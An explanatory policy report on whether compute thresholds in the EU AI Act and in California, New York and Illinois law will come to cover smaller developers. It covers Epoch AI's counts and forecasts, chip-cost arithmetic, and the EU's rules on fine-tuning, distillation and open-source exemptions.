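# Will fixed compute and capability thresholds in AI law spread to smaller developers?

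## What are compute and capability thresholds, and how can their scope grow?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in law, above which an AI model or its developer takes on duties. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, as shown by tests or by comparison with other models. The European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have built their strictest rules for general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind chatbots and coding agents, around compute thresholds. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, and the states' is 10^26.

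Few companies could train a model that large when lawmakers set these thresholds. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that "a handful of companies" were above the EU threshold and that this might change. Computing keeps getting cheaper and training runs keep growing, so a threshold that once covered only a few large companies could eventually cover startups and universities, and perhaps people who only adapt or use somebody else's model. Officials may also be able to change the threshold.

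### Counting operations

Training a language model means showing it text and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. Computers do this through arithmetic, and a FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or multiplication. The EU Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines it as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Training compute is the total number of these operations used in training. The think tank Third Way, in *What Are Frontier AI Models*, compares it to the number of times the beads move on an abacus.

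The total is easy to confuse with a computer's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, illustrate the difference with the Nvidia A100, a common AI chip. It performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, so a week at full speed comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take roughly a thousand A100s a year, and longer in practice because chips are idle part of the time while data is transferred.

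Developers can estimate the total before they start, using a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The 6 is the arithmetic for each parameter and each token: about two operations to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), then about four more to work out the correction. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text:

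6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 10 percent below the EU threshold. Training on two trillion more tokens would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count toward the total.

The legal compute totals include more than the original training run. *Recital 111*, in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The state laws include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, and they count integer operations as well as floating-point ones. Heim and Koessler argued for counting only the original run. In 2024, fine-tuning usually used about 1 percent as much compute as the original run, so excluding it made little difference to the total. Requiring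 a recount after every round of fine-tuning would subject many more parties to regulation.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers wanted to single out models that could do serious harm, but nobody can measure that directly before a model exists, so they used compute as a proxy. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, models with lower error tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can be more useful to a malicious user. Each of these relationships is imprecise, and Recital 111 of the EU AI Act calls compute only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

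A compute threshold also has practical advantages. A developer can easily work out the figure from the model's design or from hardware records, and can do so in advance because a training run of this size needs a plan and a budget. The EU's notification duty relies on this advance estimate. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's reprint of the passage, gives a provider two weeks to notify the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, once it knows that a model will cross the threshold, on the ground that training involves "upfront allocation of compute resources". Cloud companies can also check the amount of compute without seeing how the model works.

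A developer who cuts compute to stay under a compute threshold gets a weaker model, if the training method stays the same. A capability test is easier to cheat, because the developer can make the model underperform on purpose.

Cost is the reason that bears most directly on small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a 10^25 run cost about $7 million in 2024, and about $70 million for a 10^26 run. They called their assumed price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip rather optimistic, and they left out staff and everything except the final run. The European Commission gave a higher figure the same year, tens of millions of euros for 10^25. On either estimate, reaching the threshold was too expensive for nearly every startup and university laboratory, so they needed no written exemption. But this depends on the price of computation, and Heim and Koessler cited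 an estimate that the amount a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years.

They argued that these advantages justify using compute only as an "initial filter." Under their proposal, a developer whose model crosses the threshold would have to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks. The results would then determine which safeguards the developer must adopt, and it could drop the precautions if the tests showed little danger. They also thought that most AI rules should not depend on compute. Discrimination by hiring software, for instance, depends on how an employer uses the system.

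They expected the threshold to need regular revision but could not say in which direction. As algorithmic efficiency improves, the compute needed for a given level of ability gradually falls. That is a reason to lower the threshold, since next year's 10^25 model will be more capable than this year's, but also a reason to raise it, since startups and academics who would struggle with the paperwork will be able to build capable models. A regulator might also raise the threshold after learning that models above it are harmless. The US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump has since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26, and they suggested that officials check that number at least every couple of months.

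### The thresholds on the statute book

The EU and these three states have each enacted a compute threshold for general-purpose models, and two of the four already apply. The EU's has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. The National Law Review reported that EU amendments in July 2026 postponed many of the Act's other duties but left those for general-purpose models on schedule. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

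The entries below come from the statutes: the EU articles reprinted in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amends the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The state laws define a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold, and a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, also has yearly revenue above $500 million.

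| Law | Compute line | Revenue condition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Over $500 million for the upper tier | All: transparency report, incident reports within 15 days. Large: also publish and follow a safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 operations | Over $500 million for the upper tier | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement and share the regulator's costs |
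| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 operations | Over $500 million for the upper tier | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers; framework and audit start in 2028 |

Because of the revenue condition, a startup that managed to train a 10^26 FLOP model in California would have to file a transparency report and incident reports, but would not need a safety framework. In the EU, a firm of any size that crosses 10^25 FLOP must meet the full list of obligations.

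The EU's underlying test is a capability threshold, under which a model has systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Using more than 10^25 FLOP in training only creates a presumption that a model meets this test, which the provider can try to rebut. The state laws use compute alone to decide whose models they cover. Each large developer must then set its own capability thresholds in its safety framework and explain how it will respond if a model reaches them.

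### Four ways the rules can reach further

People who say that AI regulation will "expand" may mean any of four things, and only some of them involve a legislature.

Passive expansion is growth in the number of regulated models or developers while the legal threshold stays the same. Larger training runs and cheaper computing both drive it. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and the end of 2023, or tenfold in about 20 months. That growth mostly adds models from companies already above the threshold. Cheaper computing adds new companies. If the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, a training run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost $7 million around 2031.

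The frontier means the most advanced models of the day. The same authors estimate that in mid-2024, training runs of 10^26 to 10^27 operations were above the frontier, runs of 10^25 to 10^26 were at it, and runs of 10^24 to 10^25 were below it. As the frontier advances, a fixed compute threshold moves from above it to below it without any new law or rule. The $500 million revenue threshold can also fall in real terms, because none of the three state definitions adjusts it for inflation. How many models and developers these changes will bring in can only be forecast.

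In delegated revision, an agency or executive body changes the threshold under a power the legislature has already given it, so no new law is needed. The European Commission's *Article 51*, for example, directs the Commission to amend the thresholds by "delegated acts" when they need to catch up with the state of the art. A separate clause lets it designate an individual model as systemically risky whatever its compute. California's Legislature kept the power to change its threshold. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology will send the Legislature recommended updates to the definitions every year, but the Legislature would have to pass a bill to adopt them.

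A legislature can lower the threshold by passing a new law, but a new law can also narrow the set of developers covered. New York's original RAISE Act used compute to decide who counted as a large developer. On 27 March 2026, Governor Hochul signed an amendment (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026) that replaced the compute test with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the resulting group as narrower. New laws can also extend the rules to more places without covering smaller firms. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three state acts as part of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

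Finally, lawmakers can impose heavier duties on developers the rules already cover. Illinois, the third state to regulate large AI developers, was the first to make them hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Illinois did this by statute, but New York's act lets the office that administers it consider further reporting and publication requirements by rule. Neither step immediately covers new developers, though any company that later crosses the threshold will have to meet the added duties too.

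Passive expansion requires no new law, and delegated revision requires only a power that has already been granted. Lowering the threshold by statute always requires a new law. Heavier duties may come through either new legislation or an existing delegated power.

### Too wide or too narrow

The first worry is that a fixed threshold will come to cover developers it was never meant for. Heim and Koessler explained that as chips and algorithms improve, less well-resourced developers such as startups and academics could come into scope. Compliance would be a greater burden for them, and the regulator would have more developers to supervise. They already saw a version of this problem in biology, where specialised tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover those tools would apply to a large number of laboratories. According to the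 Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047, a broader California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, likewise argued that the bill might come to cover routine AI development if nobody could update its threshold to include other measures.

The opposite worry is that the threshold will miss dangerous models. Those critics of SB 1047 also warned that smaller models might reach worrying abilities through more efficient training without coming near the threshold. Heim and Koessler accepted that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and noted that a regulator who raises the threshold to spare small firms accepts more risk for society. The California Legislature wrote this concern into the law itself. It set out to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but also found that their models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional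 legislation may be needed at that time".

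## How many models and developers will a fixed compute threshold take in?

The fullest public count comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a database of AI models and the compute used to train them. Its list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch's researchers thought another 22 models were probably below the threshold but could not rule them out.

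Some other writers give a total of 12 for this threshold, and others give more than 30. Both numbers match Epoch's list, whose 33 models come from 12 developers. Most likely, some writers have reported the number of developers as the number of models.

### Who has crossed so far

Grouped by company, Epoch's list looks like this:

| Developer | Country | Models above 10^25 | Highest estimate (FLOP) |
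|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 (GPT-4.5) |
| Google | US | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) |
| Anthropic | US | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 (Claude Opus 4, speculative) |
| xAI | US | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 (Grok-3) |
| Meta | US | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 (Llama 4 Behemoth, unfinished at the time) |
| Inflection AI | US | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Nvidia | US | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Zhipu AI | China | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
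| ByteDance | China | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Huawei | China | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Mistral AI | France | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

American companies made 26 of the 33 models. The list includes no universities or small startups. Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu were young companies when they crossed the threshold, but they had raised a great deal of money from investors. The other developers are technology giants, the best-funded AI laboratories and a state-controlled oil company. Epoch's researchers also looked for models of this size in biology, audio generation and game-playing, and found none.

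Three of these twelve developers are at or barely above the threshold. Inflection reported exactly 10^25 for its Inflection-2 model, and the EU presumption starts above that number. Epoch calculated 8.4 × 10^24 for the follow-up, Inflection-2.5, but raised the estimate to 10^25 because the newer model did better on tests and Epoch assumed it had used at least as much compute. Huawei and Aramco are about 10 percent above the threshold. If the estimates for these three companies are slightly too high, the number of developers falls to nine.

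Epoch's figures could easily be too high. When a developer publishes its model's size and the amount of training text, Epoch can estimate compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. When it publishes neither, Epoch works from the number of chips and the length of the run, or compares the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known. When Epoch checked the test-score method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B it gave 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. Epoch calls only nine of its 33 entries high-precision. Eight have no compute figure, and Epoch lists them because the models perform well and their developers own enough chips.

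### The missing numbers for 2026

The evidence has become thinner since that list ended. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that half of the notable models in Epoch AI's data have no compute estimate, and that almost none of the past year's leading models has even a rough one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. The estimates Epoch does publish can be very uncertain. It labels a record "speculative" when the true value could be up to 30 times higher or lower, while the EU and American thresholds differ by a factor of 10.

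Nobody outside the companies and perhaps a few regulators has a reliable total for 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's 10^25 threshold in the following months, which would be a large increase on a list of 33.

Only scattered figures are available for the American threshold of 10^26. Epoch AI's 2025 list places xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4 above it, though the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. In September 2026 Epoch named xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. A month later the New York Times published a higher figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Parekh (2026) relays that figure in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* as nearly an octillion calculations, or just under 10^27. Google has no model in this group, probably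 because its recent models lack estimates and not because its training runs are too small.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and that outsiders had generally overestimated its compute. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported this in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the thread, thought the largest Claude models could well be above the threshold. Nesov had previously guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 series and now redid the calculations assuming a quarter of that.

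This makes Epoch's speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 look high. Opus 4 came out in 2025, and it would be odd if it used that much when most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26. Excluding Opus 4, only xAI and OpenAI have models with a published estimate above the American threshold, though Anthropic probably has at least one model above the threshold that it has not identified.

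### What the forecasts predict

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) makes projections for "notable" models. These are models that set a record on a recognised test, were widely cited or used, cost a lot to train or were historically important.

The researchers first project the compute used in each year's largest training run by multiplying the spending on its hardware, the computing power a dollar buys and the length of the run. They then estimate how the training compute of other models is distributed below that maximum. Since 2010 this distribution has kept roughly the same shape, with a few models near the top and many far below. Finally, they project how many notable models will appear each year, draw that many from the distribution, and count how many exceed a given threshold.

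If past trends continue, the researchers project 10 models above 10^26 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. They also considered two extreme scenarios. In the conservative one, investment stalls at about $30 billion for the largest cluster of chips and only one or two developers keep spending at that level, which gives 10 models by 2027 and 61 by 2030. In the aggressive one, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy and pay for a trillion-dollar cluster, which gives 80 models by 2027 and 528 by 2030.

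Another forecast, from April 2025, uses the same Epoch database. It starts from the 2017 to 2023 record and is based on several ways future releases could be distributed across amounts of compute. For the end of 2028, its median is 165 models above 10^25 (range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (range 45 to 148). The yearly count is much steadier if the threshold moves with the largest training run. Epoch's median reaches 80 models above 10^26 about a year sooner. Because both forecasts use the same database, their rough agreement is weaker support than two independent results would be.

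Epoch's median forecast for the start of 2027 is about 30 models above 10^26, while the public record in late 2026 has three or four. Missing data could explain most of the difference. But Anthropic's statement is one reason to think the true number is also below the median, because Anthropic is among the companies that release the most frontier models. The statement is weak evidence about other companies, since McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

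The other reason is that the largest known training runs have grown more slowly than Epoch assumed. In its median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, which would take it from Grok-3's 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in February 2025 to about 2 × 10^27 by February 2026. The largest published figure for 2026 is less than half that, though a company may have done a larger run without disclosing it.

The number of chips required was a practical obstacle to very large training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch researcher, surnamed You, who calculated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the time, so it would have had to commit roughly half of them for three months. The researcher thought this "would be pretty irresponsible" for a company that also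 needs chips to serve customers and run experiments. The obstacle has since shrunk. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power reached the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, more than four times the level a year earlier.

Slower growth in the largest training runs would mostly delay the forecast increases. Even in the conservative scenario, in which investment stops growing, the number of models above 10^26 increases sixfold between 2027 and 2030.

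### Why a count of models is not a count of regulated models

Both forecasts count models by compute alone, and the legal number could be smaller or larger.

The number of models covered could be smaller in Europe because, as Harned points out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the Act covers only systems placed on the market or put into service there. A Chinese or American developer can train a model above 10^25 FLOP and never offer it in Europe. A provider can also try to rebut the presumption that its model has systemic risk, and doing so should get easier as frontier models move further above 10^25.

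The number of covered models could be larger than Epoch projects, because Epoch counts training runs. It treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, since the company made R1 by training V3 further, but a regulator might count each released version separately. Public databases also miss models that a company trains and keeps to itself. The state laws cover a developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations, whether or not it sells the model.

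The forecasts also leave out more models as a threshold ages. In 2020, 10^23 FLOP was near the frontier. Epoch AI recorded 11 models above it that year and 81 by 2024. By May 2025 Epoch's researchers knew of at least 324, fewer than half of them notable enough for the kind of count the projection uses. They warn that for thresholds a hundred or a thousand times below the frontier, the true total could be four times their projection or more. This undercount now affects thresholds like 10^23, and if the frontier keeps moving, it will affect 10^25 within a few years. The missing models will mostly be less prominent ones, and smaller developers' models are likely to be among them.

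### Bigger budgets and cheaper chips

Passive expansion has two causes, cheaper computing and bigger budgets. Cheaper computing brings in new companies, but bigger budgets have contributed far more to the growth of the largest runs. Epoch projects that spending on hardware for the largest run will grow about threefold a year, the computing power a dollar buys about 1.3-fold, and the length of the run about 1.13-fold. Multiplied together, these come to about 4.4, close to the 4.6 in the median scenario. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for roughly three-quarters of the growth. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported similar growth in companies' spending on compute, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

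When Epoch's researchers varied one assumption at a time, hardware efficiency made little difference to the number of models, because they are fairly sure how fast chips improve. Their high and low assumptions for hardware and run length differ by a factor of 3 to 10, while their assumptions about investment in 2030 differ by a factor of about 300. But the price of computing still determines when a small company with a fixed budget can cross the threshold.

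That price is simple to work out. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations a second, training keeps it 40 percent busy, and it rents for $2 an hour:

10^25 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours

6.9 million × $2 = about $14 million

A run of 10^26 operations costs ten times as much, about $140 million. The assumed chip speed is close to that of an H100, which Epoch lists at 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Epoch assumes that training keeps chips between 20 and 60 percent busy. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $28 million at 20 percent and about $9 million at 60 percent.

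These figures are higher than earlier ones. Heim and Koessler estimated $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, and Harned cites an estimate of $7 million to $10 million by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The higher figures better match a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". Epoch estimates from the model's test scores that its training took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost about $50 million at $14 million per 10^25.

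Numerical precision also affects the cost of reaching a threshold. An H100's peak speed is twice as high for 8-bit operations as for 16-bit ones, and the legal definitions do not distinguish between them. A developer that trains in 8-bit arithmetic and keeps its chips just as busy therefore reaches the threshold for half the money. But 8-bit operations are less precise, so the developer does not necessarily get a model twice as good for the same money.

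The next table shows, in millions of dollars, how the cost falls if the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.4-fold or 1.3-fold a year. The first rate matches the doubling time of 2.1 years that Heim and Koessler cited, and the second is Epoch's median.

| Years from now | 10^25 at 1.4× | 10^25 at 1.3× | 10^26 at 1.4× | 10^26 at 1.3× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 14 | 139 | 139 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 51 | 63 |
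| 7 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 13 | 22 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5 | 10 |

At the faster rate, a 10^26 run would cost in about 2033 what a 10^25 run costs now. At the slower rate, the same fall in cost would take nearly nine years. Like Heim and Koessler's estimate, these figures cover only the chips for the final run, so $14 million would not be enough to build a 10^25 model.

Buying the chips costs far more than renting them. Epoch's starting assumption is that the largest runs last 100 days, and a developer needs about 29,000 H100s to finish 10^26 operations in that time. Epoch assumes a price of $24,000 to $48,000 per chip, including servers and networking, which brings the total to between $700 million and $1.4 billion. A startup that crosses the American threshold in the next few years will almost certainly rent the chips.

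### Who crosses next

Epoch projects how many models will exceed a fixed compute threshold, but not how many companies will make them. Its researchers list a forecast of developers as future work. Critics of fixed thresholds often cite the growth in models as if it showed that many more developers will come under the rules. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026) uses Epoch's projection this way. It warns that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred, which the projection supports, and describes the result as a compliance tax on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk.

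Epoch's 2025 list had an average of 2.75 models per developer, which allows a crude conversion from models to developers. If that ratio held, the 165 models projected to be above 10^25 at the end of 2028 would come from about 60 developers, and the 235 above 10^26 in 2030 from about 85. If the same dozen companies made all of them, the number of developers would not change.

The number of developers is probably well below the higher figures, because the leading companies can now train many models above the threshold at once. Epoch calculates that a laboratory with the equivalent of a million H100s could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs simultaneously, and GPT-4's training used about twice the compute of the EU threshold. OpenAI passed the equivalent of a million H100s in 2025. Much of the growth in the number of models will come from the same companies releasing more of them.

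There will be enough chips for new companies. Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 12 to 16 million H100s, of which Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together used perhaps 20 to 30 percent. The 29,000 chips needed for a 10^26 run are about 0.2 percent of the total, which is growing 3.3-fold a year, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. But newcomers lack the money to train a model from scratch, and a reason to do so when they could adapt somebody else's.

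The most likely newcomers are therefore companies that already train large models. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was at about 80 percent of the EU threshold in Epoch's data. Epoch also placed Yi Lightning, from the Chinese startup 01.AI, just under the threshold, and could not rule out that the Chinese video models Kling and Seedance exceeded it, though Seedance's developer, ByteDance, is already on the list. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the US and 30 from China in 2025. According to *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard*, which draws on Epoch's data, the two countries account for nearly all the compute that goes into frontier models, so most newcomers will probably come from one of them.

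Governments may add a few more developers. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a tracker from the Washington think tank CNAS, recorded more announcements of state-backed computing projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. About a third of the projects it tracks are for models, though that includes adapting existing models, which takes much less compute. Aramco's place on Epoch's list shows that a state-controlled company outside the US and China can cross the EU threshold.

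Universities are much further from the thresholds. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that private companies increasingly dominate ownership of the largest AI machines. A university group could rent instead, and on the table's figures the chips for one 10^25 run would cost $1.3 million to $2.2 million in about 2033, which a large research grant could cover. The chips for a run at the American threshold would still cost $13 million to $22 million that year. If cheaper computing does bring a university into scope, it will probably happen first in Europe, and not until the 2030s.

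## What would startups, academics and deployers have to do if they were covered?

A university is unlikely to train a model above 10^25 operations before the 2030s, but the EU AI Act also has a lower tier that universities and startups can reach today. This tier covers general-purpose AI models of all kinds and in practice starts at 10^23 operations. If 10^25 operations cost about $14 million in rented chips, 10^23 cost about $140,000.

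A company can come under the rules by training a model, by modifying someone else's model, or because of the terms on which a supplier provides one. New York's original law would have added distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### The EU's lower threshold

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of tasks, and gives no number. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supplied one. A developer can work through them in four steps:

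1. Estimate the training compute. Above 10^23 FLOP, a model that generates text, speech, images or video is presumptively general-purpose.
2. Check that the model really is general. A model that only transcribes speech is outside the definition even at 10^24 FLOP, and so is one that only plays chess. An unusually versatile model below 10^23 can be inside it.
3. Check whether the model is on the EU market. Downloads, paid online access and use inside a chatbot or phone app can all count, wherever the developer is based.
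4. Compare the model's total compute with 10^25 FLOP, where the systemic-risk duties begin.

The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because a passage in the Act's preamble treats models with at least a billion parameters as general. It examined eight models of roughly that size and found that most had used slightly more than 10^23. It had proposed a different value in its public consultation, but decided that several of the models behind that proposal, which came from academics and research nonprofits, were unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

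A provider in the lower tier must write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give information to companies that build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

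The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which could be several times a startup's yearly revenue. So far the AI Office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects those to continue, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

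### A university lab, and the exemptions for research and open source

Suppose a university lab trains a language model with 7 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^12) = 1.26 × 10^23 FLOP

The chips cost about $175,000, and the model is just above the indicator. The lab has no duties while it uses the model only for research, because the Act's definition excludes models in research, development or prototyping that are not yet on the market.

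Publishing the model's parameters may change that. The European Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market, and a free release can count. But the Act covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity". A university that releases a model purely for other researchers can reasonably argue that the Act doesn't apply to it, though under the guidelines this is decided case by case. The argument is much weaker if the university licenses the model to a spin-off company. When several universities build and release a model together, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider.

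If the release does count, an open-source licence exempts the lab from writing technical documentation, giving information to companies that build on the model and, if the lab is outside the EU, appointing a representative there. The lab still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data.

To qualify, the lab must publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. A licence that limits use to research or non-commercial purposes does not qualify. A university that adds such a limit out of caution could therefore have more duties than one that releases its model without conditions.

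Startups lose the exemption if they charge for commercial use, require a separate licence above a certain number of users, or offer the model only on their own website with paid access or advertising. They can still sell optional support. The exemption ends completely once a model has systemic risk, however open its licence.

The guidelines have no general exemption for small firms, but they do not count transactions between microenterprises as making money from a model. The Commission has also promised "particular consideration" in how it enforces the duties for companies placing their first systemic-risk model on the market, but the duties still apply to them.

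### A company that fine-tunes an open model

Far more companies adapt models than train them. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is whether the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

Take a company that fine-tunes an open model with 70 billion parameters, which the original developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The company uses a billion tokens of its own documents:

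Original training: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

One third of that: 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

Fine-tuning: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1 × 10^9) = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP

The company's compute is 1/5,000 of the threshold. Both calculations use the same number of parameters, so the test only compares tokens, and the company would need more than 5 trillion of them to become a provider. The chips for that would cost about $3 million. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute, and the Commission accepts that few modifications may meet its criterion now. It expects more modifications to meet it as companies use more compute to modify models.

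A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its changes and the data it added, unless the original model has systemic risk. In that case, the company takes on the full systemic-risk duties for the modified model and must notify the Commission.

The rule is much stricter for a company that does not know how much compute the original model used and cannot estimate it. The threshold is then one third of 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model, or one third of 10^25 for one with systemic risk. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the lower threshold is equivalent to training on about 80 billion tokens, which takes less than $50,000 of chip time. A startup adapting a model to a new language could easily use that much, so it has good reason to estimate the original model's compute. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent.

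A developer can also reach the top tier cheaply by modifying an existing model, because the compute used to train that model counts toward the new model's total. On a literal reading, a company that adds slightly more than 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 7.5 × 10^24 has used over a third of the original compute and now has a model above 10^25. The chips would cost about $3.5 million, a quarter of the cost of training such a model from scratch.

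Staying below one third does not guarantee that a company avoids a provider's obligations. The Commission judges case by case what counts as a significant change, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The law firm Orrick, in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), reads the guidelines as implicitly leaving responsibility with the original provider when a modification falls below the threshold, but warns that this may not hold if a licensee puts the modified model on the market under its own name.

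The American laws have no equivalent of the one-third rule. The California Legislature defined a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. On a natural reading, a company that fine-tunes someone else's 10^26-operation model is outside the law unless it uses more than 10^26 operations itself.

### Distilling a stronger model

A small company that trains its model by distilling a stronger one stays well below the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because the European Commission does not count the compute used to train the stronger model. The Commission does count compute used to generate private training data toward that threshold, even if the developer later discards the data. For the 10^23 indicator, it counts only compute that directly updates the model's parameters.

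Suppose a startup uses a model with 400 billion parameters to generate 50 billion tokens, keeps the best 10 billion, and trains an 8-billion-parameter open model on them. Generating the text takes about 4 × 10^22 operations, and the training takes about 5 × 10^20. If the small model's original training took 7 × 10^23, the total is less than a tenth of the EU's upper threshold. The compute the startup used is also far below one third of the small model's original compute, so the startup does not normally become a provider.

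New York originally took a stricter approach. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if its training compute cost more than $5 million. However, the act's duties applied only to a "large developer", defined as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A startup whose only frontier model was a $6 million distilled model would have had no duties under the act.

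### Duties that come from a supplier

A company that builds a product on somebody else's model is normally not the model's provider. It may have duties for the product, such as those the EU Act places on certain AI systems, but these do not depend on training compute.

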